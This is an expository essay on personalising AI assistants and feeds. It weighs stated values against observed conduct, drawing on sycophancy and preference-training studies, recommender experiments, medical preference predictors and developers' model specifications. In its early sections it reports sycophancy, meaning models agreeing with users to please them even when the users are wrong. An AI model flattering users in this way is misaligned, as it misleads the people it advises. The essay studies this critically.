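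Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for agreeable answers in three collections of human judgements. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one by between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and often the user was right anyway. But the collections differed sharply when the user was wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter. Visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators recruited for a study of diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

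Preference training may also get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. Models trained only to imitate example answers already had at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Neither study trained a model on ratings from a product's own users, as OpenAI had done, so sycophancy can start before preference training and still get worse when a model is trained on users' approval.

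Giving a model a description of the user doesn't avoid the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Suppose the user in the job-offer example tells the assistant that her father won't mind being alone. An assistant that has learned to please her may simply agree, and her profile could make that agreement more likely.

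### Would better behavioural signals solve the problem?

Besides clicks and session length, platforms can track whether people come back, save what they find, or regret the time they spent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a paper on the image-sharing site Pinterest, describes a system that rewards recommendations for what users do afterwards, such as saving items or finding a new use for the site. The system also treats very short views of an item as a bad sign.

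These signals help. In the two-self model, users with better things to do leave a moreish platform first, so longer sessions combined with fewer visitors are a warning sign. But a user's return shows only that visiting is better for her than not visiting. The user in the earlier example returns as reliably to the very moreish feed, where her welfare is 2, as to the feed where it is 8.

Regret is more informative. If users say they wanted to see five items but the platform recorded them viewing eight, it can work out that its feed is moreish. It shouldn't simply minimize regret, though, because people who never visit have none. Kleinberg and colleagues also suggest inserting breaks, since users who are still interested will carry on, while those who were only hooked will tend to leave.

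Agan and colleagues propose using a small survey to correct for biases in a large behavioural record. The platform would ask some users what they want to see, learn which kinds of content people engage with more than they value, and rank that content lower for everyone. This is practical when survey data are scarce, and the platform doesn't need to know in advance which biases to look for.

Each remedy adds an assumption about which signal to trust. The survey correction assumes that what people say is reliable when they have time to think, and the break assumes that an interruption returns control to the thoughtful self. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes and Kanoria, 2024) shows that a patient platform can achieve nearly the best possible engagement and user benefit together, but the platform in its model learns what users value from their choices over time. These assumptions may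 well be reasonable, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result means that behavioural data alone can't confirm them, however rich the data.

Richer signals also work better for feeds than for major decisions. A platform can compare thousands of sessions and correct its mistakes within weeks. The user will decide about this job only once, and any regret will come too late to improve the advice. If she takes it and stays for ten years, her record will look like that of a satisfied employee, even if she stayed only because she couldn't afford to leave.

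## Should personalization follow stated values or observed conduct?

The answer depends on what the system is for. To forecast a person's choice, a system should rely mainly on her conduct and stated intentions. To advise her, it should start from her stated values and use her conduct to check whether it has understood them. To act on her behalf, it needs her instructions or permission, which neither a questionnaire nor a record of clicks can replace.

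| Task | What counts as success | Most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | The person does what the system predicted | Similar past choices, intentions, circumstances |
| Advising | The advice covers what she cares about, with the weight she would give it after thinking it over | Stated values, facts about each option, conduct that doesn't fit her account |
| Acting on her behalf | She authorized the action, or would have done so | Instructions, answers to direct questions, past decisions of the same kind |

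### Forecasting a choice

Predicting a user's behaviour doesn't require knowing whether she approves of it. If she has agreed to overtime eight of the last ten times and says she will agree again, she probably will, however highly she rates family as a value. On the estimates given earlier, a value score adds almost nothing to a record of ten similar choices. The record predicts just as well when circumstances limit her choices, as long as those circumstances last. If she accepted overtime last month because of her debts, she will probably accept it this month if she still has them.

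Her record becomes less useful if her circumstances change, for instance if she pays off her debts. Her values then matter more to the forecast, but they still predict behaviour only weakly, so the forecaster should also ask what she intends to do.

Some people object that forecasting from conduct ties people to their past. This objection has little force when a supermarket predicts how much bread to stock, but it is much stronger when the forecast decides what someone is offered. If a recruiter's system predicts that a job seeker will refuse long hours and so never shows her a job that requires them, it has made the decision for her, and nobody will find out if the forecast was wrong. A system used this way should have to meet the standards for acting on someone's behalf.

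### Why advice should start from stated values

An assistant that follows a user's stated values can help her do what she would approve of after thinking it over, which philosophers call endorsement on reflection. If she regrets spending a year of evenings at the office, she would not want the assistant to treat those evenings as proof that she wants more of them. But reflection can also mislead, as when someone regrets every evening she takes off. Asking the user about particular evenings she remembers, as well as her principles, gives some protection against this.

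Following a person's own account also respects her autonomy. An adviser who relies on her conduct has to interpret it, and as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the interpretation depends on assumptions that behaviour can't confirm. The developer usually chooses those assumptions, and the user never sees them. However, she also exercises autonomy when she makes a choice, so her latest considered decision should count for more than her old scores. If she decides after careful thought to take the job, an assistant that keeps citing a questionnaire from three years ago undermines that choice.

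A third argument is that people need room to change. A system that follows past conduct will keep offering cigarettes to a smoker who wants to stop. It may also limit what people come to like. PsyPost's *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests* describes the work of a researcher named Knight, who says that many rock listeners found hip-hop abrasive at first and took a long time to enjoy it. Knight argues that if a streaming service had dominated music in the 1980s, these first reactions would have pushed hip-hop far down the rankings, and the genre might never have taken off. The example also counts against following stated values, because few of those listeners would have said that they ideally wanted to hear hip-hop. To leave room for change, a system has to show people some things that neither their stated values nor their past choices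 favour.

### What is wrong with people's answers

People may give answers that make them look good. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, note that people planning their future medical care may stress family or religious values and play down their wish for personal freedom. The user's high score for benevolence could partly reflect what daughters are expected to say. If so, an assistant that kept mentioning her father would add to the pressure on her. But she may still want help with an ideal she doesn't live up to, and the assistant can ask whether she would like to be reminded of it.

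Broad values also rarely settle a particular question. Benevolence, for example, could count for or against the job. Values still help the adviser decide which consequences to look into, and the user can then judge those consequences herself.

When two values conflict, a profile shows which one a person ranks higher, but not how much of one she would give up for the other. It may show that she puts caring above achievement, but not how many evenings she would give up for another £10,000 a year. Her past choices provide some of this information. If she has turned down weekend shifts at £20 an hour and accepted them at £30, her price for weekend work was somewhere between the two. But she may have accepted the shifts because she had an overdue gas bill, in which case that price would be a poor guide to what her weekends are worth to her now.

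Finally, people may make up an answer on the spot. In experiments published from 1971 onwards, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between two gambles and also state the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, so their preference depended on how the researchers asked. This is a good reason not to rely on a single answer to an unfamiliar question, but it doesn't favour conduct over stated values, because choosing a gamble is itself conduct and the method influenced people's choices as much as it influenced their prices. Broad values are probably less vulnerable to this effect, because people have had years to form them and people's scores on them are moderately stable over time.

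### What conduct adds, and what it hides

An adviser who ignored conduct would miss cases in which people misdescribe themselves. Someone may say she wants a quiet life but have spent ten years volunteering for every difficult project and enjoying most of them. An adviser could help her most by pointing out the mismatch.

Conduct is also more informative when observed over months rather than minutes. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that developers could move algorithms from people's "wants" towards their "shoulds" by observing behaviour over a longer period. For example, a reader may click on celebrity gossip every night but renew her subscription to a serious newspaper every year. She renews less often than she clicks, and with more thought, so the renewal is probably better evidence of what she values in the news.

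The strongest reason not to infer values from conduct is that people often have little choice. A mother who works nights because they pay more may see little of her children. A system that inferred from her diary that she cares little about family would be badly wrong. Such errors would affect poor people most, because they have fewer options and so their choices are weaker evidence of what they would prefer.

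Poverty can also distort what people say. The economist Amartya Sen has argued that people who are deprived for a long time may come to want only what seems attainable. A woman who has never been able to afford a training course may honestly say she doesn't want one. Neither her answers nor her conduct would then show what she would want if she had more money. An adviser can ask her what she would do if somebody covered the rent for a year. It can also compare her choices before and after her circumstances changed. If the user in the job-offer example avoided long hours until her partner lost his job, money is a more likely explanation for the change than ambition.

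### An experiment on ideal and actual preferences

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a system follows people's ideals instead of their inclinations. The researchers first showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked how much they *actually* wanted to read each article and how much they would *ideally* want to. They used these answers to train models that predict both ratings for ten of the articles from how inclined a person was to read each of the other 42 now or save it for later.

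In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the 42 posts. Each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten articles: the one the model predicted they would actually most want to read, the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, or one picked at random. They could accept the recommendation or have the researchers draw one of the ten articles at random. Whatever they chose, everyone read the recommended article and rated the experience from 1 to 7.

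Both kinds of personalized recommendation beat random ones on every measure. The table compares the two personalized kinds for the 2,504 people whose actual and ideal recommendations differed.

| Outcome | Fitted to actual preferences | Fitted to ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
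| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interest at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People enjoyed the ideal recommendations less (by about 0.26 standard deviations) but felt better off for having read them (by about 0.37), and neither difference is trivial. Even with the ideal recommendations, though, the average rating for feeling better off was just below the middle of the scale, and most people preferred a random article to the recommended one. Since people have to open an article to benefit from it, that preference limits how much good a platform's recommendations can do.

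Which system looks better also depends on the outcome measured. Someone who says she would ideally read about personal finance tends to say that reading about it made her better off, because both answers express the same view of what is worthwhile. Khambatta and colleagues didn't check later whether, for example, the finance tips improved people's finances, so the experiment shows that people approve more of a system that follows their ideals, at least over one article, but not that such a system makes their lives better.

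The design required stated ideals from only the first 898 people, and the models then predicted everyone else's from their reactions. Developers could therefore combine a small set of stated preferences with a large record of behaviour, much as Agan and colleagues propose for correcting biased feeds.

It is less clear whether companies would have a reason to build such a system. People given ideal recommendations said they would pay 19 per cent more for the service. But when Schleef (2026) put a price on the choice between two algorithms in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, people underestimated how much the better one would help them. For each extra dollar of estimated gain, they were willing to pay only 15 cents more on average. Users free to choose their algorithm may therefore pay too little for the one that serves them better.

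### Acting on someone's behalf: a medical precedent

A user can ignore a system's advice, but when the system acts for her, the decision may be final before she hears of it. Doctors and relatives have long had to make such decisions for patients who can't decide for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman of 26 who suffered severe brain damage after a cardiac arrest. Six months later she depends on tube feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

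In many countries, relatives are supposed to follow the rule of substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this rule into the factual question of what the patient would have decided and the moral claim that this decision is the right one. The main alternative is the best-interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever would most promote the patient's overall wellbeing.

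Relatives may know a patient well and care about her, but they are not very good at predicting what she would choose. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and co-workers found that relatives predicted patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time. Earp and colleagues report that they do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes a computer model, proposed by Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014, that would use a large survey of other people to predict a patient's choice from characteristics such as age, gender, education and religion. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient if it were based on facts about people like her rather than on her own values. Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with the personalized patient preference predictor, or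 P4, a language model that developers would train further on one person's data. Those data could include both stated preferences, such as answers to questions about treatment, and conduct, such as past medical decisions, purchases and "likes" on social media.

The proposal drew at least sixteen published responses. Some critics doubted that language models were accurate enough. Two of these critics, Starke and Jox, later helped build a prototype that used somewhat different methods and was up to 70.6 per cent accurate. Relatives are about as accurate, although that figure comes from a different study. Any such test also has to use people who can still answer, because nobody can check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity.

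Another objection is that a model can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference. Earp and colleagues reply that this would hold a model to a higher standard than relatives. If a son correctly reports that his father would refuse a ventilator, few people would disregard him just because he can't explain why. People may also care about *how* others decide for them, and may not want a model to infer their wishes from old social media posts. Earp and colleagues would let each person decide in advance whether to use a P4, which data it may draw on, and how much weight relatives should give it. They cite a survey in which only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

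Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if the patient's emails and posts contain evidence of what she would want, her family and doctors can read it directly. They can also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking, which a model loses in training. If her data contain no such evidence, the model will still produce a fluent answer, perhaps in her own style, but it will be based on patterns from other people. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find the patient's relevant statements, quote them exactly with their dates and sources, and sort them into those for and against the treatment.

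The dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because evidence comes in degrees. Twenty remarks about independence, pain and hospitals might each mean little but together support a prediction, just as an average of many acts is more informative than one. A good model might combine the remarks better than a relative reading them would. But the family would have no easy way to tell such a prediction from a guess. Earp and colleagues suggest in their 2026 reply that a P4 could give reasons, such as an email in which the patient said she never wanted to live in a certain condition. A relative could check the email, and the two proposals would then be quite similar.

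Unlike these families, an AI assistant can usually ask its user. A prediction that she would approve is a poor substitute for her approval when she can give it in one message. When she can't answer in time, the medical debate suggests that the assistant should rely on what she has said and on her past decisions of the same kind, show its evidence, and prefer actions she can undo.

### Four ways to combine the two

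Suppose a user lets an AI assistant manage her diary (the figures in this example are invented). She has told it that family evenings come before work, and people with her value profile decline 60 per cent of requests for evening meetings. Yet she has declined only two of her last ten such requests. Another request arrives for Thursday evening, when she usually visits her father.

One design treats the profile as a starting estimate and updates it with each choice. If any two decisions of this kind correlate at 0.20, as assumed earlier for single acts, a common model of yes-or-no choices gives the starting estimate about as much weight as four observed decisions. The profile then counts as 2.4 refusals out of 4, and her record adds 2 refusals out of 10, so the new estimate is 4.4 out of 14, or 31 per cent.

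| Basis of the estimate | Chance that she declines |
|---|---|
| Profile alone | 60% |
| Record alone, starting from 50% | 29% |
| Profile updated by the record | 31% |
| The same, in a week with a deadline | 20% |
| The same, in an ordinary week | 73% |

This is a sensible way to predict what she will do, but it is seriously flawed as a way to act for her, because ten decisions now almost completely outweigh what she said about her family. An assistant that accepted the meeting on this basis would be treating her lapses, if they were lapses, as instructions.

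Another design is for the assistant to ask when her stated values and her conduct diverge. It could say that she has accepted eight of ten evening meetings although she puts family first, and ask whether she wants it to protect her Thursdays. She may reply that she is on probation until June, that she hadn't noticed, or that her sister now visits on Thursdays. Each answer calls for a different action, and the assistant couldn't have told from the record which one was true. But such gaps are common. Under the same assumptions, about one person in nine with her profile would decline two or fewer of ten requests, because people with the same profile differ. An assistant that asked about every gap would be a nuisance, so it should save its questions for choices that are high-stakes or hard to reverse. It should also ask at a quiet moment, not while her manager is waiting for a reply.

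A system can also learn *situation-specific preferences*. Suppose all eight meetings she accepted fell in weeks with a deadline, and the two she declined fell in ordinary weeks. Her conduct then fits her stated values quite well, with an exception for deadlines. The last two rows of the table apply the same calculation to each kind of week separately, and the estimates point in opposite directions. The profile also has more influence on the estimate for ordinary weeks, because the assistant has only two decisions from them. But two decisions are weak evidence of a pattern, and an assistant that sorts choices into enough categories will eventually find false patterns.

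The fourth design is a *profile that the user can edit*. She might replace the line "usually accepts evening meetings" with "keep Thursdays free unless I say otherwise". The assistant would then decline the meeting, even though it might still predict that she would have accepted. That is the right result when the assistant is acting on her behalf. Some of Earp and colleagues' commentators suggest something similar in medicine, where a P4 could draft a patient's instructions while she is still well, and she could correct and approve them.

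People don't always improve what they edit. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, participants could choose advice from a person or an algorithm, and 66 per cent of choices were for the algorithm. Letting people adjust the recommendation raised this share by 7 percentage points but made the decisions less accurate. That loss matters in a task with a correct answer. It matters less when the profile describes what the user wants, since she has more authority over that than over a factual estimate. A bigger problem is that people seldom update their preferences unless prompted, as the YouTube Shorts experiment found.

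These designs work best together. The assistant could use the record to suggest changes to the profile, ask the user about the important ones, and act only on what she has approved. In the Thursday example, it could propose the rule about deadlines and let her decide whether it describes a policy or a bad habit.

### What developers tell their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. According to the document, Claude should attend to a user's immediate desires, the deeper goals behind a request, and the unstated standards an answer should meet. Claude should also respect the user's right to make decisions within her own life and give weight to her long-term wellbeing. For example, if a user says her boss will fire her unless she fixes some code, Claude should help with the code but might also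 consider whether to address her stress.

Askell and colleagues accept people's reliance on Claude if those people would endorse it on reflection, so frequent use isn't enough to show that the reliance is good for them. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, and not through compulsion. But they also warn Claude against being paternalistic or assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. So if the user asked for a letter accepting the job, Claude should presumably write it, and might mention her father once.

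OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) draws a firmer line between advising and acting. It tells models to consider how to help with users' long-term goals, but never to pursue those goals in ways the instructions don't state or logically require. For example, a model may suggest how to approach a difficult colleague, but must not message the colleague on its own initiative. It may push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests, but must respect her final decision. When it acts for her, it must stay within a scope they have both agreed on, even if going further seems best for her. Under that rule, an assistant without permission to decline meetings would have to ask her about Thursday.

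OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that cues from context, such as a user's conduct, can alter a model's tone or style, but only an explicit instruction can alter defaults such as truthfulness and objectivity. This seems a sensible division for personalization in general. A wrong guess about tone does little harm and the user will notice it, while a hidden change in what the model treats as true could mislead her for months. OpenAI also says it intends to optimize answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on its products that doesn't benefit them.

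OpenAI published a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation. The new version names five core values. One of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A new subsection explains how past conversations and stored memories should inform a model's view of what someone intends and prefers, so both conduct and stated wishes will shape its answers. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

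These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as intended.

### Consent to a value profile

People know they are describing their values when they fill in a questionnaire, but they may not know that a profile exists if an assistant infers it from their messages. Poole and Jahanbakhsh regard value profiles as sensitive personal data, so they would require consent for inferred profiles as well as for openly collected ones. They released their own test dilemmas and code but not the raw profiles, because the people profiled had not agreed to publication.

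Inferred profiles need more safeguards than questionnaires because they are less accurate and harder to challenge. On the assumptions used earlier for single choices, a system with data on ten acts of one kind would correctly classify about 64 per cent of people as above or below the median on the value behind those acts. A profile can also expose things the user never meant to disclose. For instance, a high score for tradition may indicate religious belief, and European data-protection law gives special protection to data that reveal religious or philosophical beliefs.

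Consent should be specific to each source of data and each use of it. Earp and colleagues would let people exclude some of their data, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago that no longer reflect who they are. The user might let an assistant learn from her diary but not from messages about her father's health, because they also concern his privacy. She might also accept a profile that improves the advice she gets but refuse to let an employer use it to predict how long she would stay in the job.

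How a developer stores a user's profile affects whether she can really withdraw her consent. She can read a written profile, correct a line or delete the whole thing. Marchegiani points out that if a developer has instead trained a model on her messages, the information is spread through the model's parameters, and nobody can easily tell which answers depend on it. Running the model on her own device, as Earp and colleagues suggest, would keep the data away from other companies, but she still couldn't find an error about her in the model.
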